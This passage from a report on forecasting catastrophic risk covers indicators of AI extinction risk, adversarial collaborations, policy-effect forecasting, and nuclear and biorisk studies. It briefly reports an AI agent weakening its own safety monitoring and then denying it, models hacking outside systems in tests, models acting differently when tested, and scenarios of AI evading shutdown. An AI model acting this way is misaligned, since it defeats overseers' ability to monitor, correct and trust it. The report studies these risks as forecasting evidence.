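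| People shut out of ordinary life, by 2030 | In one country, AI systems do at least one of five things, such as freezing 1% of people's assets for a year or stopping 5% of adult citizens from voting | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue, by 2030 | Revenue at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Power-seeking, by 2050 | Developers try to disable or destroy their own AI, which cost at least $5 million, after it does something like hacking, copying itself or taking over a bank account | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
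| Extinction-level pathogens, by 2030 | 60% of a panel of biologists think someone could create one within 70 years, and 30% think it could cost under $5 million | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Deception, by 2030 | An inquiry or expert panel finds that a leading company's AI deceived people in a harmful or unintended act, or the company itself reports deception | 32% | 0.98% | 0.85% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10). Some of the popular questions, such as whether AI would be able to make films, scored 0.00 for informativeness.

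The ninefold figure needs some care because the researchers compared a shortlist of the interview questions with platform questions chosen for popularity, and people who write for these platforms aren't trying to predict extinction. The shortlist included two questions that the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of the 75. One scored 0.26 percent, higher than eight of the ten platform questions, but the other scored 0.02 percent, lower than seven of them. So the interviews produced both weak and good indicators, and the quick ratings were a poor way to tell them apart. The top-scoring indicator, about mass deaths, initially missed the shortlist.

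A single person can also change the rankings in a group of eight. One superforecaster gave the indicator about people shut out of ordinary life a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, if it happened. That answer scored 25 percent, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. Without it, the interview questions for 2030 would still be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, but the order of the indicators would change. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

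The experts also valued different indicators from the superforecasters. Their top indicator, at 14.71 percent, was that by 2070 nobody has built a highly capable AI that passes tests of alignment (whether it reliably does what its developers intend). The superforecasters gave it 0.37 percent. Even a popular platform question, whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040, got 4.19 percent from the experts, compared with 0.14 percent from the superforecasters. The ninefold advantage comes from the superforecasters' ratings alone, and a survey of worried experts might not have found it.

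Seven of the superforecasters then considered four of the best indicators together, giving a forecast for each of the 16 possible combinations. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Multiplying the average increases they had given for each indicator separately would have implied a rise of more than a thousandfold, putting the probability above 100%. Officials who want to use several indicators at once therefore need forecasts for the combinations.

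### Which events would bring the two sides closer

An indicator can change one person's estimate a great deal without reducing disagreement between people. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would reduce disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

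The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the discussions, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

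Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The two sides also agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Because the two groups expect the danger in different centuries, they will not learn much about their dispute from events before 2030.

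Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The table gives the median answers for some of the most useful.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried; sceptics) | Worried group's estimate if it happens; if not | Sceptics' estimate if it happens; if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild" | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.8% | 1%; 0.1% |
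| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32.4% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 18.9% | 0.2%; 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%; 5% | 28%; 16.7% | 1%; 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%; 20% | 25%; 25% | 0.75%; 0.19% |
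| The computing power needed for the best results in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15%; 2% | 32%; 23.1% | 0.3%; 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person and its numbers need not average out.

The METR question did most to reduce disagreement. In the pair of participants typical in this respect, the sceptic started at 0.2 percent and the worried participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the event happened, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely move. If it did not happen, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, and weighting the two outcomes directly gives about 21.7. By either estimate, around 95 percent of the disagreement would remain.

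Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the worried experts becoming less worried if nothing happens. An official who hopes a dramatic demonstration will unite the experts may see them disagree more.

The alignment researchers' opinions would matter a great deal to the worried group but not at all to the median sceptic. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Each side mostly trusts people like itself. Opinions are also poor indicators for a government to watch. They can shift with fashion, and a group whose members all wait for each other to change their minds may overlook existing evidence.

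Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. They included whether American economic growth would average 4 percent a year to 2030, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. On this evidence, these questions do not belong on a watch-list for extinction risk, though they may be good questions for a finance ministry or a legislator.

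### What has already happened

Some of these events have probably occurred. One crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The worried group gave this a 10 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 20 percent, and AI has since done it. Both groups had said it would hardly change their estimates of extinction risk, so it was not a useful indicator, even though it was historic and unexpected. The sceptics' estimate would be 0.12 percent instead of 0.10 percent, and the worried group's would be slightly lower than if it had not happened.

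The deception indicator has probably occurred too, because its criteria include a leading company reporting that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. On average, the superforecasters had said that this indicator would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2, and the experts had said 1.1. Researchers could now ask both groups for new estimates and compare how much they changed with how much each group had predicted they would.

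The power-seeking indicator is harder to resolve. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Hacking is one of the listed behaviours, but the models had been given hacking tasks and told that they were in a simulation. The indicator also requires the developer to try to "disable or destroy" the system, and it isn't clear whether stopping a test would count. The question's criteria, written in 2023, are precise, but nobody foresaw this case when drafting them.

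Nothing like the two top-scoring indicators, mass deaths and people shut out of ordinary life, appears to have happened, and no two major powers have declared war on each other. A model that hacks or resists shutdown in separate tests would not satisfy the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can do all three things in the wild.

### Whether people would update as they predict

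All these scores rest on people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and those guesses appear unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in separate events. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, the median worried participant's estimate of existential catastrophe after such events was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a version of it, the estimate was 17 percent, lower than if the events did not happen. The same group went from treating the events as a sign of higher long-run risk to treating them as a sign of lower risk, though the criteria may have differed somewhat between the two versions.

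Both answers make sense, because deaths would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into action. A reader raised this point about the conditional-trees study, whose experts thought that AI shutting people out of ordinary life would nearly double the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question and that those experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a strong response. An official needs to know which effect a forecaster has in mind, because if a disaster lowers the risk only when governments respond, a government can't use the lower estimate to justify not responding.

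Forecasters' starting estimates can also change by as much as an indicator is expected to change them. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. These increases were larger than the predicted effects of most single indicators. The cause may have been news about AI or the exercise of thinking through 16 scenarios.

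McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. That would properly test the scores, and the deception indicator offers an early test. Until someone runs such a test, the scores are better for discarding weak indicators than for calculating how far an official's estimate should move. If forecasters say an event would not change their forecasts, there is little reason to build a warning system around it.

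### Following the same experts over time

A standing panel can show how opinions change as events happen, which a single survey cannot. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a group of experts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened.

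The institute first presented this result as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after criticism from readers, including titotal. An average answer of 23 percent could mean that every expert was sure just under a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", which leaves almost no chance that most of the panel would. It could also mean that every expert saw a 23 percent chance that the whole panel would choose it. An official preparing for rapid progress would want to know which of these the experts believed.

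The question also makes accuracy hard to interpret. It resolves according to the panel's opinion in 2030, so a good score will show that experts can predict one another, as with reciprocal scoring. The experts had to choose among three scenarios, with no option for "none of these", so the question would resolve to one of them even if none matched what happened. Questions about measurable events, such as the number of people harmed by AI in a year, would test accuracy better.

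A panel is most useful for finding indicators if researchers ask the same people for the probability of an event, their estimates of the long-run risk if the event happens and if it doesn't, and a new estimate of that risk once the outcome is known. Researchers could then measure directly how far people update and whether sceptics and worried experts move in the same direction. Panel members will need to stay for years, but half the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out within months.

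### From an indicator to a trigger

To serve as a trigger, an indicator needs a threshold, a body to judge whether that threshold has been crossed, a response stated in advance, and a person with the authority and money to carry it out. Neither study specified a response for any of its indicators.

The percentage score is not enough to choose a trigger, because it measures how much people would learn, not whether they would act differently. The hypothetical ban on open AI models described earlier would cost $500 billion and is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5 percent. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent would not impose it. If an indicator with a 20 percent chance of occurring would raise that estimate to 3 percent, the government could wait and impose the ban only if the indicator occurred, for a net gain of $100 billion. A 20 percent chance of a $100 billion gain makes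 the indicator worth $20 billion. If the ban cost $1 trillion, the break-even risk would be 5 percent and the same indicator would be worth nothing.

Several AI companies already use triggers of this kind. Their published frameworks list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will add before it releases a model that has them. A common example is the ability to give an amateur serious help with making a biological weapon. A company can apply these thresholds without estimating how likely extinction is, because they depend only on what the model can do now.

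Determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold has proved hard. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Written tests can show that a model knows the steps, but not whether an amateur could carry them out in a laboratory, and experiments with real amateurs are slow and expensive. Acting when a company can't rule out danger is sensible, but it makes the trigger depend on how much doubt the company will tolerate.

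Laws tend to use thresholds that are easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Regulators can check this number fairly easily, but it is only loosely related to danger, and developers can build equally capable models with less computing as training methods improve. California's law on frontier AI instead requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds.

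### Gaming, false alarms and late warnings

Once a threshold has consequences, people have a reason to stay just below it. A developer could train a model with slightly less computing than the legal limit, or choose tests that the model is likely to fail. If the trigger is that a company shuts down a power-seeking AI, the company can retrain the model instead. A capable model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Outside evaluators with access to the model would help with most of these problems. Using several indicators of the same danger would also help, since it is harder to manipulate all of them at once.

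False alarms are unavoidable for a rare catastrophe. Extinction would not follow in 97 of every 100 cases in which the indicator that raises a 1 percent estimate to 3 percent occurred. There is also an 80 percent chance that the indicator does not occur, and the risk would then be 0.5 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 percentage points of the original 1 percent, so 40 percent of the extinction risk would come without this warning.

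A weak alarm can still justify a modest response, as with the asteroid agencies' warnings. AI triggers could likewise have a first threshold that leads to more testing and a higher one that leads to restrictions. Officials would also need to explain beforehand that most alarms will pass, as astronomers did for 2024 YR4. Otherwise the public could lose patience after the first few.

Late warnings are a more serious problem because the most informative indicators tend to resolve last. In the conditional-trees study, the experts' average score was 5.9 percent for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, and 0.63 percent for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). Their top indicator, the absence of an aligned AI by 2070, can't be confirmed until 2070, but the worried group in the adversarial collaboration, which overlapped substantially with these experts, expected AI to displace humans as the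 main force shaping the future by 2045. The superforecasters' top indicator can't be confirmed until a million people have died.

Delay also makes a response less effective. Suppose that by the time the indicator raises the estimate to 3 percent, so many people have downloaded open models that the $500 billion ban would remove only a tenth of the risk instead of a fifth. Its expected benefit would fall from $600 billion to $300 billion, less than its cost, so the government should not impose it even though the warning was correct. For each indicator on a watch-list, an official needs to know how long the planned response would take and whether it would still work if it began only after the warning.

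## Forecasts of what a policy would change

An official choosing between responses to a risk needs to know how much each would reduce it. If two programmes cost the same and one removes ten times as much risk, that one is the better choice whether the initial risk was 3 percent or 5 percent. But in most forecasting tournaments, forecasters have estimated only the initial risk. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason why tournaments have played only a small part in policy debates.

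### Risk removed, and risk removed per dollar

The usual measure of a policy's effect is absolute risk reduction:

Absolute risk reduction = probability without the policy − probability with the policy

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues prefer absolute reduction, the number of percentage points by which a policy lowers the risk, to relative reduction, the share of the risk it removes. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 removes 0.05 percentage points, while halving a risk of 1 in 100,000 removes only 0.0005, although both are relative reductions of 50 percent. Dividing the absolute reduction by the policy's cost gives the reduction per dollar.

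Risk reduction per dollar can be a poor guide when an official can choose only one policy. The table extends Karger and colleagues' example of three imaginary policies, with each effect interpreted as percentage points.

| Cost | Risk removed | Risk removed per $1 million | Cost of each extra point, compared with the next cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 point | 1 point | – |
| $100 million | 2 points | 0.02 points | $99 million |
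| $1 billion | 5 points | 0.005 points | $300 million |

If the budget is capped at $100 million, the official should choose the middle policy. With $101 million, the official could also afford the cheapest policy, and the two together would remove 3 points if their effects add up.

Without a spending cap, the choice depends on how much a percentage point of risk reduction is worth. The cheapest policy is best if a point is worth less than $99 million, and the most expensive is best if a point is worth more than $300 million. If the danger is human extinction, each point prevents 80 million expected deaths, so the extra points from the most expensive policy cost about $4 per life saved. That policy is then the right choice, even though it reduces risk least per dollar.

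### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

To estimate a policy's effect, an organiser might ask for two forecasts, one assuming that the government adopts the policy and one assuming that it doesn't, and subtract one from the other. Even if both forecasts are perfect, the difference can be a badly wrong estimate of the effect, because governments often adopt a policy when things are going badly. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. The version below uses invented figures and assumes that a severe and a mild pandemic are equally likely.

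| | Severe pandemic | Mild pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 270,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that the government adopts a mandate | 80% | 20% |

The mandate cuts deaths by a tenth whether or not the pandemic is severe, which saves 20,000 lives on average. But someone who learns only that the government has adopted a mandate should infer that the pandemic is probably severe and expect 234,000 deaths, compared with 140,000 if they learn that it hasn't. An official who takes the difference between these forecasts as the mandate's effect will wrongly conclude that it causes 94,000 deaths.

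The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If Russia and the United States sign an arms control treaty, nuclear war becomes less likely partly because the treaty limits weapons and partly because the two countries were getting on well enough to sign it. Only the first reason is an effect of the treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that conditional prediction markets, which cancel all bets if the government does not adopt the policy, have the same weakness.

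As a remedy, both Karger papers propose asking forecasters what would happen if the policy started immediately, with everything else as it is now. Forecasters then don't have to work out what kind of world would adopt the policy. They give one probability for the current world and another for the same world with the policy added, and the difference is the policy's estimated effect.

The first probability already includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy anyway. Suppose this chance is 15 percent and the policy would cut the current estimate by 25 percent. The cut is then about 28 percent compared with a world that never adopts the policy. The 2021 paper suggests removing this discrepancy by adding a third question, about the outcome without immediate adoption.

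If forecasters assume that a policy starts immediately, their forecasts can almost never be resolved, because almost no policy starts that soon. Such forecasts also leave out the effect of delay. A treaty that would take ten years to negotiate may do much less good by then than it would today, and many of the important policies for long-range risks take a long time to put in place.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

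Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for distant dates, can also give forecasters a reason to work hard on questions like these. In the 2021 paper's version, the organiser pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the median of a separate team. A forecaster who expects that team to be careful and accurate therefore does best by submitting their own best estimate of the truth.

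However, forecasters could also win by agreeing on an answer that takes little work. The 2021 paper describes three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the other two must do it too to match that person's answer.

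This assumes that people who work hard reach the same answer, but participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction from AI. Private information can also distort the answers, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article that the other team has missed scores better by ignoring it. The paper suggests using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, but organisers can make this harder by keeping team membership anonymous.

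Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another (the reciprocal group) competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win only a lottery. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the accuracy group, and both beat the lottery group by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

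That is good evidence that the method makes people put in effort. But the questions were easy to research, and participants had strong reason to expect the panel to be nearly right, neither of which is true of a question about 2100.

The second test was closer to what an official would want. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters each spent two weeks estimating how many Americans COVID-19 would kill, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change that number. The teams ranked the 13 options very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would be perfect agreement). They thought the most effective option would be a combination of a mask mandate, mass distribution of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save over 40,000 lives that year. They ranked a $20 billion prize for a vaccine last.

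Both teams underestimated how many people the pandemic would kill. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020, and just under 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September. The forecasters had given about a one in four chance of a 2020 toll that high, but an official could not have told from the teams' agreement on policies that the baseline was too low.

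A ranking can still be right when the baseline is low, and later research supported parts of the forecasters' ranking, such as putting contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom. The research gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. The paper's explanation is that the order it described was stricter than most real ones, which may be right but is hard to check.

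Agreement between teams is weak evidence of accuracy if they could share a mistake. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate a policy's effect, and each is typically off by 20 percentage points for unrelated reasons. Their average will typically be off by about 2 points. If they also share a false belief that adds 15 points to every estimate, the average will be off by about 15, no matter how many people take part or how large the prizes are. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may converge on "shared misconceptions", and that this danger is greater for policy effects than for questions whose answers can be checked.

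### Six policies against nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete study of policy effects on a catastrophic risk. The researchers surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. In a second survey, nearly all of them estimated how six policies would change that chance. The researchers told them to count only what a policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world.

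The table gives the medians, with specialists first and superforecasters second. The last column assumes that a non-profit group receives $500 million to campaign for the policy.

| Policy | Share of risk removed | Percentage points removed | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25%; 15% | 0.85; 0.1 | 15%; 10% | 25%; 18% |
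| Failsafe reviews, in which each of these states looks for ways it could launch by accident or mistake | 20%; 10% | 0.5; 0.1 | 15%; 7% | 30%; 10% |
| Joint risk assessment for AI in nuclear command systems, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20%; 7% | 0.5; 0.04 | 20%; 9% | 30%; 12% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10%; 5% | 0.05; 0.01 | 6.5%; 5% | 10%; 7% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9%; 3% | 0.01; 0.01 | 5%; 5% | 6.5%; 9% |
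| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10%; 3% | 0.1; 0.02 | 10%; 4% | 20%; 5% |
| All six together | 50%; 42% | 2; 0.3 | Not asked | Not asked |

The two groups' estimates of the risk differed fivefold, but both expected the crisis network to reduce it most. Both groups also ranked the network and the failsafe reviews highest when asked where they would like the $500 million to go. An official choosing among nuclear policies could therefore use these results without deciding which group's risk estimate is right.

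The absolute figures are much less settled. Half of the specialists put the network's effect between 0.02 and 4.4 percentage points, a more than two-hundredfold range. Multiplying the medians together is also unreliable. Ten percent of a 5 percent risk is 0.5 percentage points, but the specialists' median for the test ban was 0.05. The figures differ because each column is a separate median and many people with different baselines expected no effect.

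With that warning, the table can be used to estimate roughly what the money would buy. On the specialists' figures, a $500 million campaign would raise the network's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, and the network would cut the risk by 0.85 points, so the campaign would cut it by about 0.085 points. On the superforecasters' figures, the campaign would cut it by about 0.008 points, a tenth as much. Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to judge cost-effectiveness. Much of the value of these policies probably lies in preventing wars that kill far more than 10 million people, which the survey did not ask about separately.

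If the six policies worked independently, the specialists' separate answers would imply a combined cut in risk of about 65 percent. Their combined estimate was 50 percent, which makes sense if the policies overlap. The superforecasters' separate answers would imply a cut of about 36 percent, but their combined estimate was higher, at 42 percent. Taking the median of each answer separately may explain this. People may also have lowered their risk estimates, despite the instructions, because a world in which every nuclear power agrees to all six policies sounds so friendly.

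Nobody can score these forecasts of policy effects. The study used reciprocal scoring only for the baseline and for some events that will resolve in 2030, so even that incentive did not apply to the policy forecasts. Participants who were better at predicting the others' forecasts did not have clearly different views on how well policies would work. Specialists with more years in the field expected policies to help less, which could reflect better judgment or weariness.

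The forecasters quite possibly share an error. Most of the specialists came from universities and think tanks, very few were from eastern Europe or east Asia, and the listed policies leaned towards restraint. Some specialists believe that stronger arsenals prevent war. The most visible disagreement was over removing the president's sole authority, which 8 percent of specialists and 11 percent of superforecasters expected to raise the risk, mainly by slowing the American response in a crisis.

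### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

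The institute also asked about safeguards. In a scenario where AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent with two sets of measures in place:

- AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

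The absolute reduction is 0.85 percentage points a year, or nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added, but it applies only if the scenario happens. If the scenario had a 10 percent chance of happening, and the safeguards did nothing otherwise, the expected reduction would be 0.085 points. The 0.4 percent figure is also for both sets of measures together, so a government that can get only one of them needs a separate figure for each.

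Most participants in the study had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' conditional forecast implies a risk of about 1.5 percent for 2028.

A later survey found no such rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question about 2028, and the median was again 0.3 percent. The new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have pushed the answer up. The respondents were different, and some may not have known about the test result. Still, an official who had planned for a fivefold increase once AI passed the test would have found that these forecasters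 did not expect one.

The main purpose of this survey was to predict the results of a randomised trial, which measures an effect directly. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second to succeed. In the trial, 6.6 percent of the first group and 5.2 percent of the second succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

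Superforecasters' median forecast for the AI group was the closest, at 16 percent, and virologists' was the furthest off, at 40 percent. These differences between forecasters could also be due to chance, but all three groups of forecasters guessed too high. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who correctly said 5 percent would have scored worse than one who said 27 percent.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also expected the risk to roughly double if a future trial found that AI users succeeded five times as often as the others. The trial covered only mid-2025 models, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but the exercise suggests a way around the problem of unresolvable forecasts. Researchers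 could ask forecasters to predict how often DNA screeners will catch suspicious orders, then test the screeners and see who was right, even though nobody can run an experiment on whether screening prevents an epidemic in 2028.

### What a six-week delay would achieve

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

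On that estimate, only about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay would carry through to the date that matters. This is plausible, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the pause and other companies are not bound by it. But the estimate comes from a model, and no one has measured how much later a dangerous capability arrived because a leading company delayed a training run.

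Such models depend heavily on judgment. The AI Futures Project considers the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to be the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, though a flawed one. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the task length AI would need to reach, from three years to one. If that length doubles every four months, the change brings the expected date forward by about six months, far more than two or three days.

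An error about the date matters less than it seems to, because the forecasters compare two versions of the same future, with and without the delay, and the error affects both. An error about how much progress depends on the postponed training run would not cancel out. If a twentieth of the delay carries through to the date, the date moves by two days, and if half does, it moves by three weeks.

The project also advocates a policy of its own, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios. A low estimate for one company's voluntary pause helps the case for stronger measures like this. That isn't a reason to reject the estimate, but other forecasters should try to reproduce it. The estimate also measures delay rather than risk. Amodei said he wanted to use the time for security and alignment, and the figure of two or three days doesn't include any benefit from that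 work.

### Whether officials have used such forecasts

There seems to be no public case of a government choosing a policy because of a forecast of this kind, though forecasters may have had influence in private. The 2020 tournament was the best opportunity to influence policy, because American officials were still debating many of the measures on its list and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, helped pay for the work. The 2021 paper mentions no official who used the ranking.

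The organisers of the nuclear study arranged to present it to diplomats at an event alongside the United Nations disarmament committee in October 2024, according to PR Newswire (2024). At a later online seminar, one speaker said that the Swift Centre had produced forecasts within 12 hours during tensions between India and Pakistan and the conflict between Israel and Iran (Open Nuclear Network, *ONN Webinar Recap*). Producing forecasts that quickly removes one obstacle to using them, but neither the event nor the seminar shows that a forecast changed a decision.

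The biosecurity experts rated DNA screening highly as a safeguard. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that existing US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but still do not bind all private suppliers.

The lack of a resolution date can't be the whole explanation, since governments routinely act on estimates of policy effects that nobody will verify, such as the benefits in a cost-benefit analysis of a new regulation. Those estimates usually concern options that officials are already considering. Williams and colleagues chose their six policies from interviews, their first survey and proposals from organisations that work on nuclear issues. They recommend that policymakers help choose the policies and questions next time.

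## Experiments on how probabilities are communicated and trusted

Officials have told interviewers that they have little interest in probabilities. To test how officials respond to probabilities anyway, researchers can give randomly assigned groups different versions of the same evidence and compare their reactions. Most studies of officials concern aid programmes or military operations, and few use probabilities below 1 percent, so applying their results to extinction forecasts takes some guesswork.

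### How officials react to new evidence

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would personally pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs in response. In a second experiment, they told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters. Those mayors' towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Officials can evidently act on research, but these letters were cheap and mayors could send them at once, while a forecast for 2100 rarely comes with anything so easy to adopt.

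Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far people's beliefs move. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents spread probabilities over the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two studies, and then did the same again. The researchers calculated how much weight, *k*, each person gave the new evidence:

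New estimate = old estimate + *k* × (finding − old estimate)

The right value of *k* depends on how certain the person was and how precise the finding is. Someone who expects a gain of 2 percentage points and sees a finding of 4 that is as precise as their own estimate should use a *k* of one half and move to 3. If the finding's margin of error is twice that of their estimate, *k* should be one fifth, and the new estimate 2.4.

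Respondents gave more weight to findings that were better than they had expected. In one of the main comparisons, *k* was 0.17 higher for these findings, but among people whose *k* fell between 0 and 1, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though this was statistically significant in only one of three tests. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, someone with both biases would overestimate a programme's effect by about 9 percent and be too confident in that estimate. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did but started out more optimistic and more certain. The study found no significant difference in how the groups updated.

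When respondents divided real money between programmes, they did take imprecision into account. Wide margins of error reduced the share given to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 7.1 points that larger effects added. The harm to decisions may therefore be smaller than the bias in stated beliefs suggests.

These results suggest that an official may give too much weight to a forecast that a favoured policy will work. An official might also accept a 0.38 percent estimate of the danger itself more readily than a 3 percent estimate simply because the lower number is better news, though no participant in the study faced that choice.

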